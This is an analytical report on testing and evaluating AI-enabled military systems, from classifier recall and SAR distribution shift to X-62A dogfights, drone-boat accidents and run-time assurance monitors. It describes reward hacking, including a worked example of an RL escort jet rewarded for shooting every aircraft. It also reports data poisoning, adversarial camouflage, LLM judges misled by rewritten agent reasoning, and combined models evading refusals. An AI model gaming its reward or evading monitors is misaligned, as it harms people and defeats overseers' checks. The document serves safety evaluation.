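They also need enough examples of each. If the classifier detects the hostile aircraft in 47 of 50 test images, its measured recall is 94%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 99%. The uncertainty is larger if the 50 images show only a few different aircraft, because the results are not independent.

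### When conditions change

A change in the weather, the terrain or the enemy's tactics can alter these numbers without anyone touching the software. The figures below are invented, but the arithmetic is the same as before:

| Conditions | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 47.5 | 99.5 | 32% |
| Heavy rain cuts recall to 70% | 35 | 99.5 | 26% |
| Radar echoes from mountains raise the false alarm rate to 3% | 47.5 | 298.5 | 14% |
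| The enemy launches decoys: 200 of the non-targets are decoys, and 60% of them fool the classifier | 47.5 | 217.5 | 18% |
| The jet moves to a quiet area with 5 hostile aircraft among 10,000 objects | 4.75 | 99.95 | 5% |

In the rain, the main danger is the 15 hostile aircraft that the classifier misses. Over the mountains, a pilot who sees six false alerts for every correct one may start to ignore all alerts. In the quiet area, the classifier works as well as it did in the test, but 19 out of 20 alerts are wrong.

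Published experiments on real sensor images have found much larger changes. Shaya studied networks that recognise vehicles in synthetic aperture radar images, which are pictures of the ground made by a moving radar. The standard benchmark, from the late 1990s, shows ten types of military vehicle. A modern network labelled 99.1% of its test images correctly. Shaya then blanked out the vehicle and most of its surroundings in every training and test image, leaving only a narrow frame of background. The network still scored 73.3%, when guessing would have scored 10%. The background around each vehicle was similar in the training and test images, so a network could learn to recognise the place instead of the vehicle.

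A newer benchmark has 40 types of civilian vehicle in several kinds of scene. Shaya trained networks on two simple scenes and tested them on three cluttered ones:

| What the network saw | Accuracy on held-out images from the training scenes | Accuracy on new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

The network did better on new scenes with the background removed, because the background clues it had learned were misleading in those scenes. Removing the background solved only a small part of the problem. A second network, which other researchers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images, scored 16.8% on the new scenes.

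Accuracy also depended on the radar's downward viewing angle. It was 83–89% at angles the network had trained on, but averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. Training on more angles with the same total number of images did not help.

Another of Shaya's experiments tested the effect of gaps in a library of known vehicles. At a 45-degree gap, the network identified 22.4% of images correctly when no vehicle type had training images at the test angle. When most types had such images but a few did not, accuracy on those few fell to 9.0%, and the network usually mistook them for types that were in the library. The escort jet could make the same mistake with a new airliner, or with an enemy aircraft that the jet's developers have photographed from only a few directions, and these errors would barely lower its average score across all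 aircraft types.

Detection performance does not always fall this much on unfamiliar terrain. Lekhak and colleagues compared 35 versions of landmine detectors on their corrected dataset, using images from Italy as familiar terrain and images from the United States as unfamiliar terrain. They scored each detector from 0 to 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall and counts a detection only if its box overlaps the mine well enough. The best detector on the Italian images scored 0.908. A different detector did best on the American images, scoring 0.799, but it found only 67.5% of the mines there. A programme that chose its detector using only the Italian images would therefore not have chosen the best one for the United States.

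*Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) tested one detector of small, faint objects on four sets of infrared images. The detector's score for marking the right pixels, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.608 to 0.001. The sets included satellite images of tiny ships, which looked very different from the rest.

All of these are research models that use public data, and the one in the radar study had to identify the exact vehicle type out of 40, which is harder than telling a tank from a lorry. Their results therefore do not measure how well any fielded military recogniser works, but they show that a score near 99% is weak evidence until testers have changed the scenery, the viewing angle and the mix of targets.

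### Searching for inputs that mislead the model

None of those experiments involved an enemy trying to deceive the recogniser. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of the radar field, lists deliberate interference such as jamming among the conditions a recogniser has to withstand.

In adversarial testing, testers search for inputs that mislead the model, using each result to choose the next case, as in a boundary search. DoD's AI guidebook recommends such searches because ordinary designed experiments assume that behaviour changes smoothly between tested points. Learned models often violate that assumption, so these experiments tend to make them look more predictable than they are. The guidebook also advises measuring average and worst-case performance separately, since developers can sometimes improve the worst case only by lowering the average.

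Long before a mission, an attacker can also tamper with the data used to train or test a model. DoD's manual requires survivability tests to include this tampering, called data poisoning, along with attempts to evade the model, query it or extract information from it. Testers therefore need to examine who could alter the escort jet's training images, as well as what an enemy could put in front of its radar.

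The computer tools for these searches need a simulation that officials have approved for this use. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) notes that camouflage designed in simulation may be difficult to use directly on physical vehicles, and that software for locating objects generally resists tiny changes to an image better than software that only labels images. However, *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) describes earlier research in which misleading patterns worked against several detectors, both on screen and in the physical world. An enemy may be able to prepare against a similar model, so keeping the escort jet's classifier secret is only a partial defence.

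Formal verification can rule out some failures that a search might miss, but so far only in fairly small models. The AI guidebook cites a tool that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 artificial neurons, which is orders of magnitude smaller than a large language model.

A test result also applies only to the version of the trained model that was tested. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data can produce different classifiers. Engineers may then compress the chosen classifier to fit the jet's computer, which can also change its behaviour. The manual tells testers to consider both effects. Changes in the world after fielding need separate monitoring.

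### Reinforcement learning and generative AI

The manual's main gap is that it does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI or "other advanced types of AI". DoD has promised to update the manual when test procedures for them mature. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Developers use this method for software that flies aircraft. Generative AI produces text, images or computer code in response to a request.

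The exclusion does not ban these systems, and the weapons directive still requires realistic tests of every weapon it covers, but each programme has to work out its own methods. That is better than imposing a procedure nobody trusts, which could give officials false confidence. But the manual sets no deadline for the update and no temporary limit on fielding the excluded kinds of AI, so a programme can move ahead before the procedures exist.

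The gap still appears to exist in early December 2026. DAU's log of changes to acquisition policy, with entries up to April 2026, lists no revised manual. This is weak evidence, since the log may not include every manual, but there is no public sign of a new version elsewhere.

For reinforcement learning, DoD's AI guidebook suggests measuring a model's total reward, its reward per unit of time, or a total in which later rewards count for less. It also advises testers to check that the reward matches the mission and to look for "reward hacking", in which a model earns a high reward through behaviour its developers did not want.

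Suppose developers train the escort jet's software by giving it 10 points for each hostile aircraft it destroys and subtracting 1 point for each missile it fires. The jet meets ten unidentified aircraft, two of them hostile. If it fires one missile at each and they all hit, the software earns 2 × 10 − 10 = 10 points. If it holds fire, the software earns none. The software learns to shoot at everything, and its rising reward looks like progress even though eight of the ten shootdowns are wrongful. Testers therefore need to count shots at non-hostile aircraft separately from the reward, which the guidebook calls the natural measure of performance.

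The guidebook offers much less on generative AI. The department describes testing it as "still in its infancy" and leaves a fuller treatment to later releases. One difficulty is that people often use these models for tasks their developers never trained them to do. Testers may have to find out both how well a model performs its specified task and which tasks it can be trusted with.

There is little public evidence of how programmes have used the AI guidebook. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2026) lists an online course on planning tests for AI-enabled systems, so the department is at least teaching the subject. But the course is not evidence that the guidebook has helped testers find faults in a real weapon or keep an unsafe one from being fielded.

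### Agents that plan and use tools

Generative models are also becoming parts of larger systems. An "agentic" AI system receives a goal, chooses its own steps, uses other software as tools and may keep information from earlier tasks. In June 2026 the department announced Agent Network, in which such agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

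In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), Richard, Frase and colleagues asked how much confidence existing test methods could justify in such systems. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly from the US, UK and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They concluded that the practices rest on eight assumptions, all of which agentic systems weaken. For example, testers assume that they can list the inputs in advance, that repeated trials sample the same stable process, and that a component will behave in the assembled system much as it did when tested alone.

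In one hypothetical case, an agent tracks ships at sea. When one officer relieves another, the agent passes on its own earlier guesses along with the radar observations, without marking which is which. Its behaviour now depends on a memory that did not exist during testing, but current practice does not trigger a new test because nobody has changed the software.

Another example concerns an agent that reassigns military units. It proposes moving a maintenance team between two support areas. It also proposes moving the unit that protects the main force, one hour before that force advances, which would leave the force exposed. A tester who groups both proposals as "reassignments" may check the first and never see the second.

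Richard and colleagues propose replacing a broad claim, such as "the planning agent is reliable", with ten narrower ones. Two of these are that the agent has a defined role and setting, and that a checker reviews high-consequence actions before the agent carries them out. Two others are that testers can recognise an unsafe plan even when its final answer looks acceptable, and that they can tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation between runs. Where evidence is missing, they want a named owner for the remaining risk and conditions under which the old evidence expires.

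Some of the methods discussed in the paper have serious weaknesses. Testers can use a second language model to judge thousands of long action sequences. But in one cited study, changing an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions the same raised the judging model's false-positive rate by up to 90%. Testing agents one at a time can also be misleading. In another cited experiment, two models each complied with harmful requests less than 3% of the time, but an attacker who combined them got unsafe results 43% of the time.

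The proposals remain largely untried in this setting. Richard and colleagues did not test an agentic system, and they inferred most of the problems from descriptions of the technology and the methods. Many of the methods come from preprints or other fields, and nobody has validated them for military command. The paper also does not cover how to test whether a human supervisor can control such a system, because that depends on experiments with people and on first establishing what normal behaviour looks like. A programme could use the ten claims now to organise its testing, but it would have to produce most of the evidence for them itself.

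## Moving from simulation to live tests

A classifier can be scored on stored images because its labels don't change them, but flight software has to be tested in surroundings that react to what it does. When the escort jet turns, the enemy turns too, the fighter drops out of view, and the fuel shifts in the tanks. Testers first simulate these surroundings on a computer, then replace the simulated parts with real equipment piece by piece.

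### Four stages

| Stage | What is real | Faults that testers can find |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The software | Coding errors and bad decisions |
| Hardware in the loop | The software and the jet's own computers, on a laboratory bench | Late signals, overloaded processors and faulty connections |
| Surrogate aircraft with a safety pilot | The software, a different aircraft, the air and sometimes the opponents | Poor handling of wind, noise and human opponents |
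| The jet itself on a test range | Everything except the enemy and, usually, the weapons' effects | Faults in this particular aircraft, its engine and its radio link |

For a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the jet's computers to a simulator. The simulator sends the computers the signals that the radar and other sensors would produce in flight, and calculates how the jet would respond to the computers' commands. Suppose the classifier takes 0.1 seconds to label an aircraft on an office computer but 0.6 seconds on the smaller one in the jet. At a closing speed of 500 metres per second, the enemy will be 250 metres nearer when the label appears than it was in the first simulation.

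A surrogate is a crewed aircraft that carries the software under test, with a safety pilot who can switch the software off and take the controls. The surrogate has a different shape, weight and engine from the uncrewed escort jet, so its flights test the software in real air but don't show how the jet handles. When the jet flies, testers protect people mainly by keeping them away from it. They close the airspace, fly the jet over empty land and use a command that ends the flight if it heads the wrong way.

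Each stage of trials is slower and more expensive than the last, and a failure does more damage, so engineers want to find each fault at the earliest stage that could reveal it. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) quotes an Air Force Research Laboratory director on a similar sequence: a digital test environment, a modified F-16 for exploring new behaviour quickly, and uncrewed flights for final validation.

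### Mixing real and simulated aircraft

A test flight can include simulated aircraft. Military testers call a participant "live" if a person is operating real equipment, "virtual" if a person is operating a simulator, and "constructive" if a computer generates the participant and its behaviour.

The escort jet could take off with a real fighter and defend it against twelve simulated enemies, one flown by a pilot in a ground simulator and eleven generated by a computer. The ground station would transmit the enemies' positions, and the jet's software would treat them as radar detections. If the jet fired, a computer would calculate the missile's path.

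An aircraft can't collide with a simulated enemy, and testers can repeat the same attack 20 times or add more opponents than they could afford to fly. Simulated players also let them study one problem at a time. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that engineers testing how an aircraft manoeuvres may not want a noisy sensor to confuse the result.

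Using simulated enemies limits what the test can show. A simulated aircraft usually reaches the software as a track with a definite position and speed, while a real radar may lose an aircraft in cloud or report one as two. If the jet beats all twelve simulated enemies, testers have learned about its tactics but little about its sensors. Whether its missiles "hit" depends on a model of the missile, which may be wrong. Testers also have to give the software the position of every real aircraft nearby, or the jet could dive toward one while dodging a simulated missile.

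### Checking the simulation

Every simulation includes assumptions about physics, sensors and opponents. Engineers validate a simulation by recording a manoeuvre in flight and comparing it with the same manoeuvre simulated.

Small differences between simulation and flight can matter. In the earlier boundary example, the escort jet travelled 600 metres during a two-second delay and stopped 200 metres short of the edge of its area. If flights with full tanks showed that the jet takes 0.8 seconds longer to roll into the turn than it did in simulation, it would travel another 240 metres at the same ground speed and cross the boundary by 40 metres.

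Engineers can correct the simulation to match those flights, but they then need different flights to check it, just as they test a classifier on images it has never seen. They also have to look at individual errors, not just the average. If a simulation puts the jet 200 metres too far forward on half the flights and 200 metres too far back on the other half, its average error is zero. A simulation's match with real flights in level flight is also poor evidence that it will match them in a steep turn.

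Opponents are harder to validate than physics, since engineers can measure how an aircraft turns but can only estimate how an enemy will fight.

Johnson (2020), in *Development of a Software in the Loop Simulation Approach for Risk Mitigation*, connected a small drone's autopilot to a simulator so that designers could watch and tune it before flight. Johnson noted that nobody knew how far such techniques could be relied on for aircraft of this size.

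Errors in a simulation are especially dangerous when software learns from it. Training rewards whatever works in the simulation, including manoeuvres that work only because of an error. If the simulated wings never break, training does not penalise turns that would break real ones.

### The X-62A dogfights

The developers of the first AI dogfighters had that problem. In 2023 their software flew the X-62A VISTA (Variable In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft) against crewed fighters. The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California that the Air Force Test Pilot School uses to stand in for uncrewed jets.

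The flights were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a DARPA programme that used dogfighting to build pilots' trust in autonomy. In a dogfight, two aircraft manoeuvre at close range, each trying to get behind the other. Human pilots must master the basic manoeuvres before moving on to harder missions such as escorting other aircraft, according to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), which describes one team's work.

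DARPA began with a contest held entirely in simulation, to reduce the risk of the later flights. It invited eight companies to enter, according to *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024). Each built an agent, software that chooses an aircraft's manoeuvres. The agents flew a detailed model of the F-16 against simple opponents supplied by DARPA, against each other and against expert fighter pilots. One team trained separate policies for different parts of a fight and another policy to choose among them from moment to moment.

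For the live programme, agents taught themselves by reinforcement learning in "billions" of simulated engagements. They consistently beat human pilots in simulation, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. But the simulation had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure, so some of those wins may have involved turns that a real F-16 would not survive. The team added these limits before live flights began. Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the school, said the agents moved to the real aircraft only after simulations showed they were routinely safe.

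The first live flights, in late 2022, involved no dogfighting. Two pilots sat in the X-62A and switched between agents to compare them. The team could change an agent quickly and load it from a laptop beside the aircraft, or sometimes after takeoff. According to Kohler, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The magazine says all 21 came before the dogfights, but Kohler's account, an Air Force release, can be read as including the dogfights.

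The dogfights took place over about two weeks in September 2023, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. The X-62A flew defensively at first and then took the offensive. Some engagements started with one aircraft at a disadvantage. In the most demanding ones, the two jets flew nose to nose and came as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. That is probably their closing speed, which would put them little more than a second from meeting.

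A safety pilot could disengage the agent at any time with a switch that worked independently of the agent. No pilot used the switch during the dogfights. DARPA said in a video cited by Breaking Defense that the X-62A never broke the norms human pilots follow for safe flight.

Officials refused to disclose how many dogfights the AI won, citing national security. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, argued that a win count would leave out much of what the team had tested. He had a point, since winning or losing doesn't show whether a pilot flew safely. But without the results, outsiders can't judge whether the agents flew cautiously because they were safe or because they were not fighting very hard.

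### What the dogfights proved

Kohler presents the flights as proof that safe use of this kind of AI is possible in aerospace. The flights show that a team can test learned software in a fast jet, close to another crewed aircraft, without hurting anyone, but they are much weaker evidence that the software would be safe on its own.

The team changed an average of about 4,800 lines of code per flight, so no single version got much flight testing. Even if all 21 flights had used the same software, completing them without a takeover would rule out only a failure probability of about 13% or more per flight, at 95% confidence.

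The safety pilot also makes it hard to tell whether an agent is safe on its own or only because people intervene. Suppose that on 1 flight in 100, an agent makes an error that would destroy the aircraft, and the pilot catches 99 of every 100 such errors. The aircraft would crash once in 10,000 flights with the pilot aboard and once in 100 without. Yet this agent would have an 81% chance of completing 21 flights without a takeover.

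Having a pilot aboard is still a good reason to use a surrogate. The pilot of the X-62A can take over after an error that could destroy an uncrewed jet, and can describe afterwards what felt wrong. Programmes would get more evidence from these flights if they published every takeover and near miss, along with the software version involved.

In April 2024, Valpiani said there was no pathway to certify an aircraft flown by machine learning. The next month, the AI flew Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall at more than 550 miles per hour in pursuit of a crewed jet (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). The flight showed how confident the Air Force was, but one more flight with a pilot able to take over added little evidence of safety.

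In September 2024 the X-62A also tested automatic limits on its flight. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports success at all 14 test points, including some in which a pilot tried to breach the limits. A test point is one planned manoeuvre or condition, and a flight can include several.

The X-62A was still a long way from combat conditions. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) noted that it lacked real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries, and missions other than air-to-air.

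### Evading a missile and intercepting a jet

Two later projects brought the tests closer to those conditions. During the Have Remy project in late 2025, the X-62A received a simulated warning of a missile launched from the ground. The AI carried out an evasive manoeuvre without the pilot's control, according to Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026). Because the missile was simulated, the test could not show whether the aircraft would detect a real one in time.

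Test pilot students helped design the scenario and shape the agent's training. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) describes how the company's engineers trained the agent on billions of simulated missions in hours. The students tried the agent in an F-16 simulator and then flew it through more than 100 test points.

The engineers also checked the simulation by using monitoring software to measure how closely the agent's behaviour in flight matched its behaviour in simulation, and by recreating in the simulator what they had seen in flight. There they could find a fault, fix it and test the update within hours. Recreating flights is a sensible check, because a simulator that cannot reproduce a past flight is unlikely to predict a new one. Lockheed gives no figures for how closely the behaviour matched.

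The company calls this cycle "Fly-Fix-Fly", the name of a practice that the department's guidebook warns against. The approach is less risky here than it would be in an uncrewed jet because a pilot is aboard, the missile is imaginary, and each fix is tested in a simulator. But the updates are so frequent that each version has only a short test record.

In April 2026, in tests called HAVE HEAT, the X-62A used an infrared pod, which detects the heat of other aircraft, to complete 27 intercepts of a crewed T-38 training jet in eight flights. During the earlier dogfights, the AI flew while people locked on to the targets, which means keeping a sensor on one aircraft continuously. This time the AI locked on by itself, a spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*).

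The agent therefore had to fly using incomplete, noisy data instead of the clean tracks of a simulated target. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) says that integration and ground testing took three months. The announcement gives the number of successful intercepts but not the number of attempts, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

An intercept is also only part of an engagement. To intercept the T-38, the AI had to find it, follow it and fly to a good position. The published accounts do not mention jamming, decoys, or a second aircraft that the AI had to leave alone. An escort jet that did equally well in this test might still shoot down a friendly tanker.

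The aircraft will next get a modern radar. The Air Force expects to finish installing it and make some limited flights by the end of 2026, then resume more elaborate tests in early 2027. In a parallel project in April, the team tested another company's agent and tighter rules to keep the aircraft within set limits, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

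### The YFQ-42A crash

The X-62A's flights went well partly because its airframe was familiar. Uncrewed wingmen are new aircraft, and one crashed on 6 April 2026. It was a YFQ-42A, a prototype that General Atomics had built for the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme. According to General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026), it crashed shortly after takeoff from a company-owned airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt.

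The YFQ-42A that crashed was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) says a safety review found that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, causing the crash. The company changed the software, reviewed the accident with the Air Force, and resumed flights on 21 May after technical authorities endorsed the changes.

The centre of gravity is the point at which an aircraft balances. It moves as the tanks empty and missiles leave the wings. An autopilot uses the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity to calculate how far to move the control surfaces. If the centre of gravity is further back than the autopilot's figure, the nose will rise more sharply than calculated. An error in weight is also dangerous at takeoff. If the autopilot's figure is 4,000 kilograms but the aircraft weighs 5,000, the aircraft will need about 12%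 more speed to leave the ground than the autopilot has allowed for.

In the wingman programme, the autopilot is separate from the "AI pilot". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) explains that the autopilot handles the basics of flying, while mission software chooses manoeuvres based on a human operator's directions. A programme can therefore test its AI thoroughly and still lose an aircraft to an error in the autopilot.

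Which earlier test should have caught the fault depends on how the miscalculation arose. If the formula was wrong, engineers could have found the error in simulation by running the autopilot with many combinations of fuel and payload and comparing its results with independent calculations. If the formula was right but used a wrong number, the simulation might have hidden the mistake, because a simulator that takes its weight figures from the same file as the autopilot will contain the same error.

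The best check in that case is to weigh the aircraft. Suppose the escort jet's nose wheel, 2 metres behind the tip of the nose, carries 500 kilograms, and its main wheels, 6 metres behind the tip, carry 4,500. The jet then weighs 5,000 kilograms, and its balance point is (500 × 2 + 4,500 × 6) / 5,000 = 5.6 metres behind the tip. If the autopilot's figures are 4,000 kilograms and 5.2 metres, engineers can find the fault before anyone starts the engine. They would need to repeat the check with different fuel and missile loads, because the autopilot's figures could be right with full tanks and wrong with half-empty ones.

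A surrogate flight would probably not have helped, because an F-16 has different weight, balance and flight controls. The maker's experience probably would not have helped either. General Atomics has logged more than 9 million flight hours with other uncrewed aircraft, but the fault was in a newly designed, high-performance autopilot made for this prototype, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*.

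Earlier flights of the YFQ-42A had not exposed the problem either, though the type had flown regularly since its first flight in August 2025. So the crash probably involved a condition those flights had not covered, or a change to the aircraft or its software. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter programmes, said the team had "pushed the envelope", which fits the first explanation but does not confirm it.

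Helfrich described the accident as "failing forward" and said the programme was set up to learn from such events. The Air Force would rather take risks in testing than in operations. That is a reasonable defence of losing an uncrewed prototype over empty desert, where the precautions for people on the ground worked. It is less convincing if a cheaper test could have revealed the wrong weight and balance figure, since engineers check weight and balance early on any aircraft.

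The pause did not delay the programme much. While General Atomics investigated, ordinary airmen from an Air Force unit, rather than engineers or test pilots, flew Anduril's competing YFQ-44A. In Defense One's *General Atomics pauses drone wingman flight tests after crash*, Rebecca Wasser of Bloomberg Economics predicted that the accident would have little effect on the competition. Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026) reports that the Air Force awarded production contracts for both aircraft on 17 June, four months ahead of schedule and less than four weeks after the YFQ-42A returned to the air.

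### Drone boats and small drones

The Navy had a series of failures with uncrewed boats in 2025, several involving the connection between one company's boat and another's software.

In May 2025 the Navy tried to launch 30 boats running Anduril's autonomy software. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, and crews worked through the night to tow them ashore, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. Stopping is a common response to a fault and often the safest one for a single boat, but 30 stationary boats became a potential hazard to the other vessels in the exercise. Testing the response on one boat at a time would not have revealed that problem.

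On 23 June a support boat was towing a 16-foot drone boat out of a Californian harbour when the drone accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. The Navy first said the drone had received an "inadvertent command" that turned on its engine, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. The Navy did not say whether a person or a machine had sent the command.

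Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* gives a fuller account, in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). An operator on the dock had mistakenly sent a message that disabled the lock on the drone's autonomous mode. Once that mode came on, the software required the drone to stay 80 metres from all other objects. The drone was tied to one of them, so it could not get that far away however hard it pulled. The towboat's captain had no way to take control. For reasons that remain unclear, the drone later turned and advanced on the captain in the water, until another towboat moved between them.

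The 80-metre rule was a sensible precaution at sea, but it made the drone dangerous under tow. Engineers could have looked for this hazard with System-Theoretic Process Analysis and then tested it in a simulation that included a rope and a towboat. After the accident, the makers added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently. Those changes make the same mistake less likely, but neither would enable the software to detect that its boat is under tow.

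A month later, during another test off California, one drone boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, a second boat hit its side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters, which obtained videos of the crash, reported that the boats were made by rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both this collision and the June capsizing involved human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software.

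After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, which had supplied autonomy software for some of the boats, including the one in the June accident. L3Harris said that it stood behind the product's safety and that the operator who made the June mistake did not work for the company.

In July 2026, a BlackSea boat of the same type, fitted with a warhead, hit a decommissioned warship during a Pacific exercise and blew a hole in its hull, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026). Several days earlier, US forces had used a larger Saronic boat in combat for the first time. The exercise strike shows that the warhead worked and that the boat could reach a target, but not that the Navy has solved the communication problems of 2025, which involved several boats and people working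 close together.

Small military drones have also failed in tests, though their makers have disclosed less about the causes. In November 2025, two of Anduril's Altius drones crashed during Air Force tests in Florida, one after nosediving 8,000 feet, according to Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. The company called such incidents isolated and said Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours. It did not say how many flights had failed, so the figure cannot be used to estimate reliability.

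Anduril did explain two other faults. A software error made an Altius launch tube recoil unsafely, and the company stopped the demonstration, corrected the error and flew two days later, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. Anduril's small Ghost X helicopter spun out of control near soldiers in Germany in January 2025 because of a rotor problem, which the company says it has fixed. In Ukraine, Russian jamming cut an earlier Ghost model off from satellite navigation. A source told Reuters the company had misunderstood how jamming and terrain could disrupt flight plans. A test range without realistic jamming would not have exposed that weakness.

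The wingman programme divides its work much as the boat projects did. General Atomics and Anduril build the aircraft, and six companies may supply the mission software. The software follows a common government design so that the Air Force can move it between aircraft. In February 2026 the Air Force had a different company's software working in each prototype, and Anduril's aircraft has switched from one supplier's software to another's in flight.

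Two aircraft and six software suppliers make 12 possible pairings, not counting new versions. Each pairing the Air Force wants to use needs its own hardware-in-the-loop tests and flights, because software that works in one aircraft may misread a signal or a delay in the other. The number of pairings will fall if the Air Force chooses one main supplier, as it plans to do by summer 2027, about a year after it ordered both aircraft into production.

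## Limiting what the system can do while it runs

An aircraft and its software can pass every test and still meet a situation in combat that no tester tried. Engineers can prepare for this with run-time assurance, in which a separate, simpler monitor checks the system while it runs and takes over before the system crosses a safety limit.

### How the parts work together

The usual design has four parts, according to Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial whose lead author works for the Air Force:

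- The primary controller carries out the mission. It can be a neural network, conventional software or a human pilot, and engineers do not fully trust it.
- The backup controller does one simple thing, such as levelling the wings and climbing.
- The monitor predicts whether the aircraft is about to cross a safety limit.
- The decision logic chooses which controller's commands reach the aircraft.

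These parts repeat the same cycle many times a second. If learned software were flying the escort jet, one cycle could go like this:

1. The learned software proposes a command, such as a steeper dive after a target.
2. The monitor calculates where the jet would be a moment later if it followed the command.
3. From that point, the monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre from start to finish.
4. If the simulated manoeuvre stays within the limit, the jet follows the proposed command. If not, the backup controller flies the jet.

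The monitor checks whether the backup would still work after the command, because if it waited until the jet reached the limit, the backup might have no room left to act.

The backup manoeuvre also has to end in a safe state. A ground vehicle can stop, but an aeroplane has to keep moving, so engineers often end its manoeuvre in a level circle, which is safe only until the fuel runs low.

The decision logic also needs a rule for returning control to the primary controller. If it returns control as soon as the danger passes, the primary controller may repeat the command that led the backup to take over, and the two controllers may alternate rapidly and wear out the machinery that moves the control surfaces. Some systems therefore keep the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as a clear flight path or a reset by a human operator.

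### Why the proof gets smaller

If the backup works from every situation the monitor accepts, and the monitor and decision logic work correctly, the jet will stay within the limit whatever the primary controller commands. Engineers therefore have to prove the safety of only the small parts, which may be simple enough for formal verification, rather than that of a neural network with millions of parameters.

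The proof also still holds when the primary controller changes. Updating the escort jet's classifier could mean repeating 299 trials of how well it recognises aircraft, but it would not affect the proof that the jet avoids the ground, provided that proof never relied on the classifier. Hobbs and colleagues see run-time assurance as a near-term route to certifying autonomous controllers, and the standards body ASTM has published a standard for using it on uncrewed aircraft.

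The primary controller still has to be reasonably good. If it makes an error that would crash the jet on 1 flight in 100, and the safeguard misses 1 in 1,000 of those errors, the jet will crash about once in 100,000 flights. If the primary controller makes such an error on every flight, the jet will crash about once in 1,000 flights. A jet whose backup keeps taking over also won't complete many missions. The calculation assumes that the safeguard is no more likely to fail when the primary controller does, which may be false if both use the same navigation data.

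The Department of Defense calls run-time assurance a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomy in its guidebook on testing autonomous systems, meaning that the wrapper always responds the same way to the same inputs. The department expects this to let testers try riskier behaviour, as the automatic flight limits on the X-62A were meant to do. The drawbacks include a more complex design, extra computing that may slow the system down, and the work of verifying the monitor.

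### Safe sets and barrier functions

A system's safe set contains only the situations from which it can still avoid crossing its limit. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour has not hit it yet, but the car is already outside its safe set because no brakes could stop it in time. Better brakes would make the safe set larger.

Engineers can describe a safe set with a margin, *h*, which is positive inside the set and zero at its edge. For the car, *h* is its distance to the wall minus its stopping distance. For the escort jet, *h* could be its distance to the boundary of its assigned area minus the distance it needs to turn back. In the earlier example the turn took 5.5 kilometres, so a jet flying straight at the boundary from 8.5 kilometres away has a margin of 3 kilometres.

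A barrier function uses this margin to restrict the commands the jet may follow. In a common version, every command has to satisfy:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*k* × *h*

Here d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which the margin changes, and *k* is a positive number that engineers choose. The margin can shrink quickly when it is large, only slowly when it is small, and not at all once it reaches zero.

With *k* set to 0.1 per second, a margin of 5,000 metres may shrink by up to 500 metres per second, and a margin of 1,000 metres by up to 100. In the earlier example, the jet approached the boundary at 250 metres per second with a 50-metre-per-second tailwind, so its margin shrank by 300 metres per second. That is allowed until the margin falls to 3,000 metres. From then on, the software chooses the permitted command closest to the one the primary controller proposed, and the jet begins to curve away.

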